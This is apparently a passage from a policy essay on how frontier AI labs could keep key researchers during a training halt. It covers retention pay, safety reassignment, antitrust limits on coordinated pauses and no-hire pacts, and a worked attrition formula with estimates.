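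One argument against moving staff to safety work is that a lab may have too few safety researchers to supervise them. The second commenter thought a lab could absorb the rest of its staff fairly easily if safety already took up dozens of percent of its people and resources, but that the switch would probably fail if safety work was tiny. Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers wants half of them on safety. If it starts with 20 safety researchers, each would have to guide 24 newcomers. If it starts with 200, each would guide one or two. Capabilities researchers may also find safety work frustrating, because they can usually see from a test score whether an idea worked, and many safety questions have no agreed score.

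People who have built their careers on training larger models, and own shares whose value depends on it, also have a motive to conclude too soon that the danger has passed. Even if they are excellent at the technical work, they may be the wrong people to judge when it is finished.

Safety work can also make models more capable, so *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggests limiting the data and computing power that safety researchers use during a pause, or capping the capability gains their work may produce. Those limits would protect the purpose of a halt, but researchers without plenty of computing power would lose one of the best incentives to stay.

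A lab could offer its reassigned researchers computing power at little extra cost. Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud capacity "regardless of actual usage", according to The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi. Letting researchers use idle chips would therefore cost the company little beyond what customers might have paid for them.

Allowing small capabilities experiments could also help a lab keep its researchers, but it could make the halt less effective. In the earlier example, it doubled the length of halt the researcher would accept, from 15 months to 30. Alaga and Schuett warn that if researchers keep improving their methods on small models, capabilities could jump suddenly when large training runs resume.

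Staff might also doubt that the lab would keep its promises. The commenter who wanted a gradual shift to safety admired OpenAI's 2023 commitment of 20% of its resources to the problem, but OpenAI dissolved the team leading that effort less than a year later.

### Freedom to publish and paid leave

A lab could let its researchers publish more during a halt, which would appeal to those who miss open science. The biologists in Stern's study gave up about a quarter of their pay for that freedom. But Alaga and Schuett say that a developer whose model shows dangerous capabilities should not publish related research, because others could use it to build similar models. Capabilities researchers would therefore be free to publish mainly on safety, which may not be the work they want recognition for. Publishing would also make researchers more visible to recruiters.

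Paid leave would suit researchers who dislike every alternative role or need a rest. The forum post suggests offering up to several years of it. Researchers on leave remain employees, which keeps them from joining a rival, much as garden leave does. In California, though, they could resign and start elsewhere at once. During a long leave, their skills would also go stale faster than if they did safety work, and they would contribute nothing to ending the halt.

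One commenter objected that a lab that pauses is already throwing away its lead, and that it would be defeatist to spend billions keeping researchers idle when rivals would eventually train other people. The objection is strong for a halt of many years. For a halt of six months or a year, a lab only needs to keep enough knowledge out of its rivals' hands to protect its lead for that time.

### Pay that holds its value

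Another commenter on the post wanted labs to pay people mainly in money that would keep its value if capabilities work stopped, and someone replied that labs could also buy back shares they had already granted. Both measures address the loss of wealth, but they affect departures differently.

A lab could give researchers a reason to stay by guaranteeing a minimum value for their unvested shares. In the earlier example, the share price fell by 40% and a researcher's unvested shares dropped from $8 million to $4.8 million. If the lab promised to pay the $3.2 million difference on the original vesting dates, a rival would again have to spend $8 million to cover her loss. This is better targeted than buying back vested shares, which makes staff richer without giving them a reason to stay. It is also better targeted than replacing future share grants with monthly cash, which protects staff from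 a fall in the share price but removes the unvested equity they would forfeit by leaving.

A retention grant is money an employee receives only by staying until a set date. Because California bans stay-or-pay clauses, the lab would do best to pay at the end of the period. Paying for each month of the halt would reward staff for prolonging it, and paying when training resumed would reward them for declaring the safeguards ready. A fixed calendar date avoids both problems, but many people may resign the day after it, as they sometimes do when a large block of shares vests.

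### What one package would cost

Suppose a lab pays 150 key researchers $5 million each, on top of their normal pay, to stay through a one-year halt. This would cost $750 million. The table compares that with Anthropic's finances, using figures reported by thezvi.

| Anthropic's finances | Amount | $750 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | 4.5% |
| Revenue, 12 months to September 2026 | $35 billion | 2.1% |
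| Adjusted operating profit, July to September 2026 (from an 11% margin) | About $1.8 billion | About 40% |
| Cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | $131.7 billion | 0.6% |

The package would cost about as much as one week of Anthropic's contract for computing power with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month under that contract from December.

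For most of the 150, $5 million would probably be enough to match a rival's offer. The researcher with unvested shares would gain $3.2 million by moving if the rival replaced the shares at their old price. Adding the $400,000 a year that the researcher in the other example would give up to do frontier work makes $3.6 million. But $5 million would not match an offer like the one Meta reportedly made to Ruoming Pang. If five of the 150 had offers of $50 million a year, matching them would add $225 million to the bill, and their colleagues would probably hear about the higher pay.

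Much of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway. If 25 of the 150 would otherwise have left and the package kept them all, the lab would have paid $30 million for each departure it prevented. It cannot easily pay only those 25, because everyone would then have a reason to look for an outside offer.

Choosing the 150 would cause resentment too, and Anthropic refused to favour individuals in this way when Meta was recruiting its staff in 2025. Paying each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees $5 million would cost $26.5 billion, about three-quarters of a year's revenue.

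The package would also be harder to afford in a second year. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, so a long halt would probably reduce the revenue that pays for the package. A smaller lab might not be able to afford even one year. Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in 2025, and the same package would use more than a third of that.

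For a rich lab and a halt of about a year, the sixth premise is weak as a claim about money alone, but stronger as a claim about researchers who want to train the next model, because no payment lets them do that during the halt.

### Published conditions for restarting

Publishing the conditions for restarting would help researchers judge how long a halt will last. Those with outside offers could then wait for a particular test result instead of guessing. Announcing conditions is easy, but writing good ones is difficult. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the threshold for resuming stricter than the one for stopping, for example by requiring a model to pass more varied tests. They also expect whoever makes the decision to need some discretion, which makes the restart date harder to predict.

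Conditions can fail in two ways. If the lab repeatedly misses its own targets, staff who had been waiting may leave together. And if everyone's shares depend on passing a test, people will be tempted to train models to pass it without making them safer. An outside auditor with private tests would reduce that temptation and make the conditions more believable to staff who suspect their executives will change the targets.

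### How a joint halt changes outside offers

A coordinated halt would also help a lab keep its researchers, because the other labs could not offer frontier work either. The researcher in the earlier example would leave if she expected her lab's halt to last more than 15 months. If every lab she would consider had also halted, she would gain nothing by moving, however long the halt lasted. If the best job still available was at a company whose frontier work she valued half as much, she would leave only if she expected the halt to last more than 30 months.

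GovAI's coordinated pausing scheme is a detailed version of this idea. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models, and other developers pause work on similar models when they learn of the result. The model's developer investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

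The paper does not discuss staff leaving, but several details of its proposal would affect them. A lab's researchers might have to stop because a competitor's model had failed a test, which they could find harder to accept than stopping over a danger in their own. The pause covers "similar" models, but that term has no fixed definition, so someone might move to a lab whose next model is just different enough to escape the pause. Alaga and Schuett expect the other developers to want to restart before the one whose model failed. If they did, that lab would be the only one halted again, and its rivals could recruit its researchers.

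The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which differ in how sure a researcher could be that rivals had stopped. The last column shows each version's risk under American antitrust law, which protects competition, as assessed by Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

| Version | Who checks that rivals have stopped | Frontier jobs elsewhere | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
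| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from the public and whistleblowers | At any lab that carries on | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The other labs, using contract penalties | Few, unless a member pays the penalty and carries on | High |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | Few among members | Lower, but still real |
| Pausing required by law | A regulator | Mostly abroad | Largely disappears |

### Why labs cannot simply agree not to hire

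More directly, other labs could promise not to recruit from one that had halted. Silicon Valley companies made similar promises in the 2000s, and in September 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements, mostly between pairs of companies, not to cold-call each other's employees. The department argued that the agreements reduced competition for skilled workers and were illegal in themselves, because no legitimate joint project required them. The companies settled at once, without admitting wrongdoing, and accepted a five-year ban on such agreements.

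About 64,000 technical workers then brought a class action, claiming that the agreements had held down their pay. In 2014 Judge Lucy Koh rejected a $324.5 million settlement with Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe as too low. The following year she approved one of $415 million, or about $6,500 per worker before legal fees. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm had already settled for $20 million.

Those agreements mainly barred companies from making the first approach, so an employee could still apply for a job. A pact to protect a halted lab would have to go further, because its researchers would be looking for work themselves. It would also take away their bargaining power just when the halt had reduced the value of their shares. Good intentions would be a weak legal defence, and the department has said since 2016 that it may bring criminal charges over bare agreements not to hire.

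Companies can lawfully agree not to hire each other's staff if the agreement is reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project, such as one in which two companies lend each other engineers. Labs might argue that a joint halt was such a project, but courts would first have to accept that the halt itself was legal.

A lab may decide on its own not to recruit from another, because a decision by one company is not an agreement. Several labs would be taking a risk if they announced the same decision on the same day.

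### Whether labs may agree to pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output because competitors would be promising not to develop and release products.

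Even if a court weighed benefits and harms, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, since the dangers could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not customers. But he points out that a lab's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

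His argument also implies a problem for keeping staff. Researchers would believe in a joint halt if the labs promised to stop, allowed inspections and accepted penalties for cheating, but those measures would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

European law raises a similar problem. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition in technology that cleans diesel exhaust. A halt would differ in holding back a technology that might cause harm rather than one that reduces it. Still, the case shows that companies can break European competition law by agreeing to slow technical progress, even without fixing prices.

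On 12 September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in an American court, claiming that this was an illegal agreement and would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The subscribers do not object to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

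The case is still at an early stage. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that a judge had refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI from those against the other companies. That ruling was procedural and did not settle whether anyone broke the law.

The labs disagree about how much legal protection they need. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin the work. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that his colleague Chris Lehane also said the three companies could cooperate on safety without a waiver. The labs may have different kinds of cooperation in mind, since sharing safety methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing when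 to stop training.

AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Existing exemptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer only partial protection, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight. Alaga and Schuett propose using a section of the Defense Production Act that shielded companies cooperating during the COVID-19 pandemic.

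A law requiring every lab to stop would largely remove the problem, because labs obeying a law would not be conspiring with each other. A court order could have a similar effect. On 12 November four nonprofits asked a California court to bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If they won, researchers could not escape the halt by moving between those five companies. But the order would have to survive appeals, and the nonprofits rely on a state unfair competition law that nobody appears to have used to stop a whole industry's research.

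### Who would stay outside

If Meta did not join the halt, it would be the most obvious destination for researchers who left. Huamani lists four labs whose leaders endorsed a slower pace in September, and Meta is not among them. Days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns" (September 2026). Meta can match frontier pay and has its own chips.

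An American agreement or law would not cover foreign labs either. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that any pause by American developers would be too short for Chinese companies to catch up meaningfully. Yeni Şafak now cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that freely downloadable models, some of the best of which are Chinese, trail closed ones by only about four months. In a year-long halt, a Chinese lab could become the only place to train the most capable models, which would tempt some researchers despite the difficulty of moving abroad.

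Investors could also fund researchers who had just left the leading labs to start their own companies, as they did when David Silver raised $1.1 billion. That weakens Alaga and Schuett's argument that if the leading labs pause together, investors will have to keep funding them or accept lower returns from weaker ones. A founder would still need a huge number of chips to reach the frontier. Their paper suggests that cloud companies could refuse computing power to anyone who breaks a pause, which would stop many such start-ups. It also advises labs not to retaliate against developers that stay out of the pause, because that would increase the antitrust risk.

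## A worked estimate of the staff a halt would cost

A short calculation can combine the premises to show how strongly a halt would have to push researchers out before it did serious damage. The result is not a forecast, because nobody has measured the most important input.

### The formula

**expected leavers = N × (1 − e^(−h·k·m))**

N is the number of people in the group the lab is worried about, and h is the share of them who leave in a normal month. The halt lasts m months and multiplies h by k. If k is 1, the halt doesn't change the leaving rate. If k is 3, people leave at three times the usual rate, and if k is below 1, some people stay who would otherwise have left.

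The formula uses the constant e, about 2.718, because each month's leavers come from a group that has already shrunk. The term e^(−h·k·m) is the share of staff still at the lab when the halt ends, so 1 minus that term is the share who have left.

Rivals' offers and researchers' wish to keep doing frontier work raise k, while retention pay and good alternative work lower it. The formula estimates how many people would leave, but not how much their loss would hurt the lab or help its rivals.

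### The ordinary leaving rate

The value of h comes from SignalFire's two-year retention figures. If 80% of staff remain after 24 months, as at Anthropic, then e^(−24h) = 0.80. This gives h = −ln(0.80) ÷ 24, or about 0.0093, so slightly under 1% of the group leaves each month. OpenAI's 67% retention gives an h of about 0.0167.

This assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave in any month, although new recruits tend to leave sooner. Semafor also warned that retention at OpenAI and Anthropic was hard to assess in 2025 because both companies were so young and small.

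Because the figures cover all staff, h is probably too high for researchers. SignalFire found that engineers at large technology companies left less often (9%) than sales and design staff (13%). If 9% is a yearly rate, h is about 0.0079. That is lower than either lab's figure, but fewer people at those companies receive offers from frontier labs.

### Choosing the multiplier

The values of k below are assumptions. Two episodes described earlier give a rough idea of which values are plausible for a unilateral halt, though neither episode was a unilateral halt.

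In Levine's survey, 34% of stem cell laboratory heads expected to leave, compared with 21% in other fields. Those shares imply a leaving rate about 1.8 times as high among the stem cell group, though they reflect only intentions.

The other is Apple's core model team, which had roughly three times as many known departures as the 9% yearly rate would predict. Meta's offers and Apple's decision to use outside technology probably explain some of them.

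For a six-month unilateral halt, the low value is therefore 1.5 and the middle value is 3. The high value of 6 is a guess for a halt that staff do not expect to end on time.

A coordinated halt could push k below 1. According to Nolan, 39% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic or OpenAI. If all three labs halted and those people stayed, k would be about 0.6. Some would go to Meta or a start-up, so the middle value is 1 and the high value is 2.

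For a two-week partial halt, the values are 1, 1.5 and 3. Most researchers would gain little by leaving over such a short halt, but a few might already have been close to leaving.

### Three cases

The group is 150 key training researchers, as in the earlier example of retention pay. Two weeks count as half a month.

| Halt | Two-year retention | No halt (k = 1) | Low k | Middle k | High k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
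| Two weeks, partial (k = 1, 1.5, 3) | 80% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Two weeks, partial (k = 1, 1.5, 3) | 67% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Six months, unilateral (k = 1.5, 3, 6) | 80% | 8 | 12 | 23 | 43 |
| Six months, unilateral (k = 1.5, 3, 6) | 67% | 14 | 21 | 39 | 68 |
| Six months, coordinated (k = 0.6, 1, 2) | 80% | 8 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| Six months, coordinated (k = 0.6, 1, 2) | 67% | 14 | 9 | 14 | 27 |

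In the middle unilateral case at 80% retention, h·k·m is 0.0093 × 3 × 6, or about 0.167. That leaves 84.6% of the group at the lab, so about 23 people leave. Eight of them would have left anyway, so the excess attrition is 15 people, or a tenth of the group.

The same rates apply to the few people who are hardest to replace. Suppose only three people fully understand how the lab's pre-training works. The chance that at least one of them leaves is about 15% in an ordinary six months, and about 40% at triple the usual departure rate.

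### What the 2026 pauses could reveal

OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks. At 80% retention, we would expect about 0.7 of the 150 to leave in that time, or about two if the pause tripled the leaving rate. That increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary turnover, since two or more people would leave in about 15% of fortnights without any halt. Having no leavers wouldn't prove much either, because even at the tripled rate there is a 12% chance that nobody goes.

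The pause was also partial, since smaller-scale training continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the pause affected only 50 of the 150, tripling their departure rate would raise the expected number of leavers from 0.7 to 1.2.

Some researchers waited longer than two weeks. On 18 August, many experiments on OpenAI's Astra models were still stopped while the company moved work to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment. Capabilities researchers may therefore have been idle longer than safety researchers, but OpenAI has not published how long each team waited.

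Anthropic's delay to pre-training could be more informative. Over six weeks, a group of 150 with 80% retention would normally lose about two people, or about six if the departure rate tripled. Anthropic could probably notice that difference, but outsiders would miss it unless the people who left were well known.

With a group of this size, a lab would need about three months to tell with reasonable confidence whether the departure rate had tripled. In that time, four people would leave on average at the ordinary rate and 12 at the tripled rate. The chance of eight or more departures would be 6% at the ordinary rate and about 92% at the tripled rate.

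Even a perfect count would be a poor guide to a longer halt, because k probably depends on how long people expect the halt to last. The researcher in the earlier example would stay through any halt she expected to end within 15 months, but would leave at once if she were sure it would last three years. A lab full of people like her would have a k of 1 in every short halt and a much higher k in a long one.

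### The break-even

Rearranging the formula gives the multiplier k that would cause a given loss. If s is the share of the group that leaves, then k = −ln(1 − s) ÷ (h·m).

| Share of the group lost | Six months, 80% retention | Six months, 67% retention | Twelve months, 80% retention | Twelve months, 67% retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 5.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
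| 50% | 12.4 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.5 |

A lab with 80% retention would lose half the group in six months if k were about 12. Around 16 of the 150 would leave in the first month, when one or two would normally go. At 67% retention, a k of about 7 would be enough, because more people were already leaving.

If losing a quarter of the group would do the damage, the objection to halting requires a much smaller k. At 67% retention, a k of 2.9 would cause that loss over six months, and Apple's model team came close to that multiplier without a full halt. Over a year, the group would lose more than 10% of its members to ordinary turnover at either retention rate.

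### Departures that come together

The formula treats each resignation as independent, so it fails when one departure prompts another, as in the threshold model. The OpenAI revolt is an extreme example. If the roughly 700 signers had all left within a month, k would have been above 140, a value no one would have estimated from ordinary turnover.

An average can also hide the risk of a collapse. Suppose a six-month halt has a 90% chance of leaving departures at the usual eight people and a 10% chance of starting a chain reaction in which half the group, or 75 people, leave. The average is about 15 departures, or a k of just under 2, but neither outcome is 15 departures. A lab might accept losing 15 people but not a 10% chance of losing 75.

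### When people leave

Departures may also cluster around particular dates. If the rate is normal for three months and then five times normal for the next three, the formula still gives 23 leavers at 80% retention, the same as a steady tripling. But only four of them leave in the first three months, so a lab that checked then would see nothing unusual. Other researchers may wait until training resumes, or until a large block of shares vests, so the count should continue for some months after the halt ends.

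Share sales could confuse the count of departures at Anthropic this winter, because some people may resign once they have sold enough to feel secure. Financial Express lists further releases of insiders' shares on the 27th, 48th, 62nd and 76th days after the listing prospectus. These dates run from about mid-December to early February and overlap with the pre-training delay.

The count also has to exclude dismissals, since dismissed researchers did not choose to leave. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around 1 October, more than a group of 150 would ordinarily lose in a month at OpenAI's retention rate.

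### Staff kept and gained

The estimate should count safety-minded researchers who would stay because of a halt, but only if they are in the group of 150. Suppose 30% of the group support the halt and leave at half the usual rate, while the others leave at four times the usual rate. At 80% retention, the lab would lose about 22 people over a six-month halt, only one of whom supported it.

The loss depends on the share of staff who support a halt. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, guessed that the 1,386 people who had by then signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter made up 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees. She is quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. With 10% supporters instead of 30%, the loss would be about 27. Signing is a poor measure of support for a unilateral halt, so the true share could be higher or lower than Wang's figure.

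New recruits offset departures only if they can do the missing work, so the lab might do better to estimate the loss separately for each skill than to subtract all arrivals from all departures.

A hiring freeze could leave the group smaller by more than the extra resignations would. Zeki's 2025 ratio for OpenAI was 5.7 arrivals per departure. If that ratio applied to the group of 150, it would normally hire about 80 people in the six months when it lost 14. A halt with a k of 3 would add about 25 departures, so the group would lose about three times as many people to the freeze as to the extra resignations. The ratio covers research and engineering staff generally, and a training team may grow more slowly. A halted lab would also need fewer new people until it resumed.

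### What a lab knows that outsiders do not

The multiplier k, which ranges from 0.6 to 6 across the three cases, matters most, and almost no measurements from a real halt narrow that range. By comparison, the estimates of h differ by a factor of about two, and the lab decides who is in N and has some control over m.

A lab has much better information about its own people. It can name the 150, look up how many left in each of the past several years and see when each person's shares vest. It also knows about many of the outside offers, because employees often ask it to match them. And it would see recruits turn down its offers before many staff resigned. SignalFire estimates that candidates accept 95% of Anthropic's job offers, so a clear fall in that rate after a halt would be an early warning.

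According to Axios reporting summarised in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, Anthropic's interviewers also ask job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One anonymous candidate, whose account is unverified, said they would not be happy. Hiring people who can accept that outcome should lower k, though candidates have a reason to give the answer the company hopes for.

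OpenAI could learn more from what its researchers did. Its August pause stopped some people's runs while others continued, so it could compare how many people in each group left. Rivals were recruiting from both groups, so this would be better than comparing one month's departures with another's. With only one or two departures expected in each group, OpenAI would have to follow them for months or combine the figures from several pauses.
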